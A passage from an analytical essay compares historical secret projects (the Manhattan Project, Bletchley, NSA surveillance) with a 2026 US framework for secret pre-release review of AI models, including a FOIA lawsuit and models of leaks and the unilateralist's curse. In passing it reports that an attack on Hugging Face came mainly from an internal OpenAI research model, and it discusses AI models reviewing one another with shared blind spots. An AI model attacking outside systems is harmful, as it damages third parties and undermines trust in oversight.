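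GOLD EAGLE has an obvious reason to keep its list of unrepaired flaws secret, since the list would help attackers. Coordinated disclosure keeps flaws secret for the same reason, but with a planned end to the secrecy, while the order sets no date for publishing anything. The order also does not specify what happens if the NSA wants to leave a flaw unrepaired so that it can spy on foreign computers. The government has a separate process for weighing such choices, but the order does not specify whether the clearinghouse has to use it. The government could publish its rules for these decisions without revealing any flaws.

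### A framework for invited companies

The agencies finished the framework on time, around 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official would not describe the contents and said that if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

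On 4 August officials went through the document with a group of companies, and people briefed on the meetings soon described parts of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. For the 30-day review, it limits employees' access to the model and requires a high-security environment and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

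The framework reportedly leaves out open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release, which limits what it can achieve. The exemption spares small developers a burden, and a review could not lead to the recall of a published model anyway. But because a published model can't be recalled, a test before release would be the government's last chance to learn of a danger in time to ask the developer to wait. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the next day that the administration was considering whether to extend the framework to open models.

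Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A nearly finished model most closely matches what customers will get. But the attack on Hugging Face in July came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and a review just before release would not have caught it.

The companies that officials had not invited knew even less. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry fears that these companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. It added that the administration planned a public event to promote the framework, which it was refusing to release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers worried customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have the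 government's approval.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy filed a request with four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It asked for the framework, the participants, the terms and the legal authority, and said it did not want the classified benchmark or thresholds. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, replied that limited resources would delay its answer. Two of the other agencies missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to treat the request as urgent. The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the release of the records by the end of the month.

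In mid-September the White House's science office released the first records, 132 pages with nearly all of them greyed out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned from them only that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government later declined to produce the key documents.

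The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index, which lists each document and the reason for withholding it. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every one of them in full:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, with a discussion of legal authority
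- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in total, that named trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release

The listed messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was approving partners more than a month before it had finished the rules for approving them. It sent one every three days on average, which suggests that the arrangement was in regular use. The only legal authority the government cited was a draft of the order that the president was about to sign. The index lists no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

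| | What officials had said by August | Government's position on 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Classified | Not part of the request |
| Text of the framework | Unpublished, apparently unclassified | Withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 |
| Names of trusted partners | Unpublished | Withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 |
| Legal authority | Unpublished | Draft order withheld under Exemption 5 |
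| Terms of GOLD EAGLE | Unpublished | No such record listed |

### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been imprecise, or someone may have classified the document later. The 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify documents even after someone has requested them, if a senior official takes part and considers each document separately. But if the framework and the 28 messages were already classified when company employees received them, those employees should have had clearances.

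Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. The government relies on the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which also shields the companies in GOLD EAGLE. That act mainly protects details of cyber threats and defences that companies pass to the government, so it is not obvious how it would cover rules the government wrote itself. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises an earlier case in which the court treated Exemptions 1 and 3 as raising much the same question, whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. The government relied on a different statute in that earlier case, so it is a limited guide to this one.

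Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. Officials say they derived the names of the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. This is the most straightforward of the claims, because competitors would like to see a company's customer list. But Anthropic named 11 of its partners in April, so companies do not always treat such names as confidential.

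Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that a court would treat as privileged, such as a lawyer's advice, communications with the president's advisers and discussions before a decision. It fits the draft executive order well, since officials need to be able to argue over a draft in private, but it fits the framework less well. Courts have generally refused to let agencies use the protection for discussions to hide a final policy that they apply, and officials had already shown the framework to outside companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who also filed a request, told The Daily Signal that the agencies carrying out the order do not have executive privilege.

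The Freedom of Information Act also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) explicitly asked for this. The government replied that it could not separate anything from the 60 pages. I find that hard to believe of the framework, since its outline was already public in the executive order and reporters had described much of the rest.

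A judge may still order the release of some of these records. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims. A victory for Protect Democracy would produce only documents, not a ruling on whether the framework is lawful. By its own terms, the executive order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court.

### What the public needs to know

Besides the customer lists, officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. The last reason is weak because agencies often publish rules and revise them later. That the framework is changing may even strengthen the case for publication, since outsiders could find mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

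National security is a better reason for secrecy, but it does not apply equally to every part of the programme. It clearly covers the benchmark and the threshold. It probably also covers some of the framework, since knowing where a model is during a review and who can reach it would help a thief. A published list of partners could help attackers, just as a list of OpenAI's testers could. But national security does not explain why the public cannot know which law officials rely on, what happens when a developer disagrees with them, or how they choose partners.

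Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and no opponent of the AI industry, made a similar distinction. He accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." The Next Web reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest companies and leaves everyone else guessing. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours light regulation, said that keeping the framework secret went against the rule of law.

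Favouritism is the most serious of their concerns, because early access to a covered model is valuable. A bank or software company with early access can repair its systems months before its competitors, and may also learn sooner how the model could help its business. If officials pick partners from the customer lists of a few large developers, other organisations may have little chance of being chosen. Protect Democracy says independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to apply.

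Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on the group's behalf that the administration has used its powers to reward some companies and punish others, and should not expect blind trust. Hickok points out that the defence secretary had boasted online that he had "kicked" Anthropic out of his department's building for good. None of this proves that officials chose any partner unfairly, but a refused company cannot check whether they did because it has no criteria to compare itself with.

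The government has a reasonable answer to the complaint about its legal basis. Officials need little authority to look at a model that a company has chosen to show them, and the order disclaims any power to block a release. This answer works only if the arrangement is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime", and the directive of 12 June lends some support to his description. The text of the framework would help to settle whether the arrangement is voluntary, because it would show what happens to a developer who declines to share a model.

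The government has published no results from its reviews, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether they have made any model safer. Aya Ibrahim, in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, complains that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. Protect Democracy gives the example of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and its outside investigators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, which other developers could use to improve their own systems, but those developers could not find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

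Most of the people who could correct the reviewers work in the executive branch. Hickok notes that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for legislators. Congress could still demand answers or withhold money, and it is better placed to do so than it was during the Manhattan Project because every member knows that the programme exists.

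### Secret tests with public results

A government can keep a test secret and still publish the results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that examines frontier models, publishes findings but withholds details of its methods. The GAO did much the same on 18 November, when it released the results of covert tests of four AI platforms. A company that knows a test is coming can prepare for it, so the GAO had good reason not to announce its tests beforehand. That reason largely disappears once the test is over, though keeping some details of the methods secret still helps if the auditors want to reuse them.

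This approach has drawbacks. A company cannot easily challenge a result without knowing how the testers reached it, and outside scientists cannot repeat the work. Adversaries may also learn from the findings alone, for example, that a certain model is unusually good at attacking networks. But the public can at least compare the published results with what the companies claim and with what happens later. The American testing centre had been publishing its own findings before June, so the United States would not need a new institution to resume.

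### The Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, after a series of security breaches by AI models, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The government announced it openly, and its known members hold public office. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is the deputy head, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is a member.

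The force holds some meetings in private. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg report, describes one at the White House in November. An official, who would not be named because the meeting was closed, said that the commerce secretary, the national cyber director and Kratsios had discussed testing models before release under the June order. Michael described his work with AI companies on procedures for reporting incidents.

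Officials at the meeting also urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months, hoping that companies would report serious ones. A month earlier, the force had warned developers to report and fix incidents or face unspecified consequences. Limiting liability might well bring in more reports, since a company that fears punishment has a reason to keep quiet. But those reports would go to the government, and unless officials pass them on, the owners of other vulnerable systems will still not learn what went wrong.

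## What the cases have in common and where they differ

| Case | Size | Hidden | How long | Who could intervene | Result | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission physicists, 1939–40 | A few laboratories, then a small committee | Measurements and papers | Weeks in 1939, up to six years from 1940 | Any author or editor | Failed in 1939, held in 1940 | Silence alerted Flerov; outsiders lost five years |
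| Manhattan Project | 125,000 at its peak | Purpose, designs, budget | Over three years | The president and a few officials | Built the bomb | Later programmes copied the hidden budget |
| Bletchley Park | 120, growing to about 7,000 | The broken ciphers | About 35 years | Churchill and senior officials | Shortened the war | Distorted history; hid Colossus |
| NEST | Up to 600 on a deployment | Existence at first, then members and searches | Existence until 1977 | Energy Department, FBI, Congress | No real bomb to find | Residents might get no warning |
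| NSA surveillance | Three people at the Justice Department until 2003; total unclear | Existence, legal basis, bulk records | Four years for wiretaps, nearly 12 for phone records | The president; from 2004 a court | Limited value | Bulk collection that a court later found unauthorised |
| Software repairs and restricted AI models | 16 people for DNS; about 200 organisations for Mythos | Flaws and tools for finding them | Months | Vendors and AI companies | Many repairs, slow installation | Outsiders stayed exposed for longer |
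| MIRI | A small nonprofit | Most research results | Since 2018 | Its leaders and donors | Main project failed | Nobody else can learn from the dead ends |
| AI companies and a proposed state project | A few dozen insiders, in Kokotajlo's scenario | Unreleased models, incidents | Days to months | Executives; partly regulators and invited evaluators | Unsettled | Late warnings to victims |
| US rules for testing AI | Several agencies and invited companies | Benchmark, framework, partners | Since mid-2026 | Officials, Congress, courts | No published results | Refused companies cannot check why |

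Team size explains little of the difference between the better and worse results. MIRI's project failed even though its team was tiny, and the Manhattan Project built its bomb with an enormous one. Five other conditions seem to matter more, though each has at least one exception.

### Five conditions and their exceptions

A team does better when it can check its own work. A wrong key at Bletchley produced gibberish, so the codebreakers could tell within hours whether they had the right one, whereas MIRI's researchers had to rely on their sense of becoming less confused. But checking only helps if someone is willing to act on the result. The FBI checked the NSA's tips and found that hardly any were significant, yet the surveillance went on for years afterward. A team can also be right without running a test. The physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the air could not try it on a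 small scale, but they knew enough physics to put limits on the answer.

It also helps if only a few people can fix the problem. Sixteen experts could plan the DNS repair because a handful of vendors wrote nearly all the software. But Szilard's 1939 pact also depended on only a few laboratories, and it collapsed when one declined. The people who can design a fix are rarely the only ones who have to use it. A month after the DNS patch came out, at least 30 per cent of name servers were still vulnerable.

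Secrecy has a clear purpose when an adversary who learned the secret would adapt. Dönitz adapted on suspicion alone. Al-Qaeda would probably have adapted too, but that did not justify hiding the NSA programme's legal basis from the Justice Department's lawyers.

A fixed end date has worked well for software flaws, but it does little when the people who want an extension also write the case for it. The NSA's programme seems to be an example. Its authorisation ran out about every 45 days, and according to the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), each renewal included a finding that an extraordinary emergency still existed. The CIA analysts who described the threat did not at first know what their assessments were for, so they could hardly say whether the surveillance was helping.

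Deadlines can also be too short. The draft of the June 2026 order on AI testing gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the final version gave it 30. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the change because companies could now comply without delaying a release. "In the AI race, every day counts," he wrote. He may be right, but his argument doesn't address how long a proper examination takes.

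The last condition is an overseer with real power. The surveillance court got little from the NSA until the government needed its approval, and then it could impose limits. People without that power are easier to use just to make a programme look properly approved. Alberto Gonzales told the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community that the attorney general's signature had value for "purely political considerations" if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the programme. The inspectors interviewed about 200 people, but five who could have explained a great deal about how the programme began declined or did not reply: David Addington, Andrew Card, John Ashcroft, John Yoo and the former CIA director George Tenet.

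EPIC's *Inspector Generals Release Report on President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a notice from a privacy group that had sued for the legal opinions, says the inspectors found that weak oversight helped to make the programme ineffective. EPIC's reading goes further than the inspectors' own words. It is plausible, but the Manhattan Project and Bletchley both achieved their aims with almost no outside oversight. An overseer also needs its own information as well as the authority to say no. The surveillance court had that authority, but in 2009 it let the bulk collection of phone records continue because the government insisted it was vital.

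Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so nine cases are too few to show how much each one contributes. They do suggest, roughly, that checkable work and a short list of repairers help a team succeed, while a deadline and a strong overseer mainly limit the harm its secrecy does to everyone else. Bletchley had neither a deadline nor a strong overseer. It still did its job, but most of the harm from its secrecy came in the thirty years after that job was over.

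### How long a group can keep quiet

A team that depends on secrecy has to avoid leaks for as long as the work takes. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) built a simple model of this to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that a leak by any member, deliberate or accidental, exposes the secret, and that leaks are rare and independent.

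Suppose each of N people has a chance p of exposing the secret in a given year. The group can then expect about pN leaks a year, and pNt over t years. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − exp(−pNt).

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff as keeping the secret and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time Snowden acted. That makes pNt about 0.69, so p is 0.69 divided by 180,000, or a little under 4 in a million. His own formula differs slightly and gives 4.09 in a million. He used this figure because it was the lowest of the three and therefore the most favorable to the view that secrets can be kept.

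With that value, a group of 100 people has about a 0.2 per cent chance of exposure over five years, and a group of 100,000 has about a 71 per cent chance over three. Grimes's formula gives 63 per cent for the larger group because it caps the expected number of leaks at one a year. The two versions give the same result for small groups.

The larger group resembles the Manhattan Project, which kept its purpose from the American public for over three years. This may have been luck, but a better explanation is that most of its workers didn't know the purpose themselves. If only 2,000 people knew they were helping to build a bomb, the chance of exposure over three years falls to about 2.4 per cent. That drop is a fair estimate of the protection Groves hoped to gain by dividing the work into compartments.

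*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) gives compartmentalization as one of its main objections to Grimes's model. Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 as potential leakers, although only a few hundred might have needed to know that a Moon landing was faked. Grimes accepts that only people with enough knowledge should count, but he thinks a scientific fraud would have to involve nearly everyone in the field, because other scientists would otherwise notice it.

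The same objection also makes small teams look less safe. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, each of them must have been about a hundred times more likely to expose it than Grimes estimated. With that value, the formula gives a team of 100 insiders about an 18 per cent chance of exposure over five years, instead of 0.2 per cent. In another of his three cases, the FBI's crime laboratory had about 500 staff, and a colleague exposed its bad forensic work after six years, which gives a per-person chance of exposure sixty times higher than his PRISM estimate. On that figure the team of 100 has a risk of about 11 per cent, so the 0.2 per cent should not be treated as a measurement.

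Other errors, by contrast, make the estimate of p too high. All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out, and a secret that people are still keeping cannot enter the data. He also counted only the last 25 years of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched Black men with syphilis for 40 years without properly treating them or telling them what they had. He left out the earlier years because he considered the study unethical only from the time penicillin was shown to work. Hagen rightly objects that the men were deceived from the start, and that what matters is how long people kept the secret. Counting all 40 years lowers the Tuskegee estimate of p from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million.

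A leak also does not always expose a secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, came forward too. According to Hagen, little changed until Snowden produced documents. The Manhattan Project illustrates Hagen's further point that many plots need only temporary secrecy, so later exposure is not a failure.

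For a secret team with foreign rivals, the biggest gap in Grimes's model is espionage. The model covers exposure to the public, but a spy tells one government, which then keeps quiet. If none of Bletchley's 7,000 staff had died, the formula would put the chance of public exposure at about 56 per cent over the 29 years between the German surrender and Winterbotham's book. The public heard almost nothing in that time, but Moscow had known since 1943 at the latest. The model also leaves out people who work a secret out for themselves, as Flerov did from the absence of published papers and Halvar Flake did from a few basic sources on DNS.

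The original equations wrongly let the chance of exposure fall as members of the group died, even though nobody can take back a leak. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations about five weeks later in *Correction*. The results for groups of constant size, including all the figures here, did not change.

### The unilateralist's curse

The number of groups also matters when each could take the same risky step. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups that all want the common good but judge it imperfectly. If any one of them can act alone, the group with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. Harmful acts will then happen too often, even if no group is selfish or biased. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

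Suppose five groups consider an act that would in fact do harm, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. If they vote instead, three or more must be wrong at once:

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0086.

That is about 0.9 per cent. The only difference is that the decision now follows an opinion near the middle instead of the most extreme one, since the groups are no wiser than before.

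Secrecy makes the curse worse because it hides the other groups' refusals. Suppose good and harmful acts are equally common, and each group judges both kinds correctly nine times in ten. A group that judges an act good, and knows of nobody else who has considered it, can put the odds that the act is good at 9 to 1. Each refusal by an equally competent group should divide those odds by nine, so after four refusals they are 729 to 1 against. If the groups all work in secret, one may go ahead at 9 to 1 because it doesn't know that four others considered the idea and rejected it.

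A careful group could guess at the refusals. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that a group's choice matters only if no other group acts, so the group should ask what it would mean if all the others had held back. But every group can reason this way. If they all hold back whatever they think, their restraint is no evidence of their opinions, and each group is left with its own judgement again. Groups can avoid this by acting only some of the time when they favour the act. With 15 groups that are each right 75 per cent of the time, and that consider wrongly acting and wrongly holding back equally bad, a group that favours the act should go ahead about 15 per cent of the time.

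This is clever, but it is hard to imagine a committee doing it. Each group would also need to know roughly how many others there are, which is hard to know when the groups are secret. Mistakes would still occur as the number of groups grows, whereas a majority vote quickly becomes very reliable.

The figures of 41 per cent and 0.9 per cent hold only if the groups make mistakes independently. If all five used the same faulty test, they would be right or wrong together. The chance that at least one acts would then fall to 10 per cent, but the chance that a majority is wrong would rise to 10 per cent. The quality of a review therefore depends on how differently the reviewers work, and the number of reviewers is a poor measure of it.

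Secrecy can also protect against the curse when the dangerous act is publication, because fewer people know the secret and might wrongly decide to reveal it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen not to tell. Then staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, who thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, pieced the mechanism together and printed it. Joliot likewise chose to publish in 1939 when others had chosen not to.

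A vote isn't always possible either, because sharing the evidence may be the thing in dispute, as it was for Szilard. It may also be unclear who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues mostly discuss groups that are able to act, but they note that this leaves out people who chose not to develop the ability because they thought the act was wrong, and the millions it might affect. A vote among AI laboratories on whether one of them should carry out a pivotal act would leave out nearly everybody.

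### Which cases reach the record

One objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay against the idea, cites the three philosophers' admission in the original paper that history does not clearly support their advice. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Thomas Tamm, whose call to a newspaper helped expose the NSA's wiretapping, might have lost a vote too.

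Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone acts that went well more readily than those that went badly. They also suggest that past societies were too deferential, so a push towards acting alone may have done some good by accident. Neither answer settles the question, because nobody has a complete list of lone acts.

Secret teams present the same difficulty in a worse form. If 50 of 100 such teams succeed, and the public eventually hears about 40 of the successes but only 10 of the failures, historians will find a success rate of 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, but agencies have more reason to publicise a success than a waste of money. It took almost six years and a lawsuit for the Justice Department's inspector general to release even part of the full report on the NSA's surveillance.

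The public record is partly biased against secret teams, because reporters look for scandals and agencies keep quiet successes secret when they want to repeat them. Hagen notes that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still intact, however many there may be. The nine cases here are also not a random sample, since each left enough documents for outsiders to study, which is unusual. Files on the most recent cases have had the least time to be opened, so the costs of those cases may look smaller than they are.

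We also lack a proper comparison, because no similar project to build an atomic bomb was run openly. The closest may be genetic engineering in the 1970s. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, which produced guidelines with broad support. This shows that experts can manage a frightening technology without hiding it. But the microbiologists had no wartime enemy racing them and no codebreaking to keep secret, so we can't infer from their case what openness would have done at Bletchley.

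### What carries over to AI

Training the most capable models takes huge data centres, much as making uranium-235 took huge factories. Groves could not hide Oak Ridge from its neighbours, and a company or state cannot easily hide a data centre from satellites, though it can hide what is happening inside. Overseers therefore at least know where to inspect, an advantage they would lack with a small biology laboratory. That advantage shrinks once training ends, because a finished model can run on far less hardware than it took to make, and a thief can copy it.

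The small number of leading developers also helps. In 1940 Gregory Breit controlled American fission research through a few journal editors, and today a government can invite the most important AI companies into one room. If each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, a single meeting to share their evidence could be very valuable. The companies' rivalry makes such a meeting awkward, and it may raise antitrust objections.

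Their judgements are also less independent than one might expect from the number of companies. METR has examined both OpenAI and Anthropic, so anything METR's methods miss could affect both. AI models now do much of the reviewing, and copies of one model share the same faults. Secrecy about methods makes these shared weaknesses hard to correct, because companies cannot tell whether they are all relying on the same weak test.

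Wartime experience is a poor guide to how long an AI secret will last. The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb, even with spies at Los Alamos, because it still had to build the factories. Anthropic expected many rivals to match its restricted model in 6 to 12 months. Software spreads quickly, and developers with similar chips and training methods tend to make similar discoveries. A secret AI team can therefore expect to gain months, and its secrecy achieves little unless it has a plan for using that time, such as repairing software or testing a model more thoroughly.

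The greatest difference is that AI security has no agreed test of success. Detonating a bomb shows whether it works, but a team could sincerely report that its AI system is safe and be wrong. Officials have not publicly agreed on which models are dangerous enough to examine. Sacks said the June order should cover only "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", but the threshold is classified. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as an open question.

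Conner also asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, the United States would lose one of its few sources of independent opinion. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has its own staff and tests, and might notice something that American reviewers missed.
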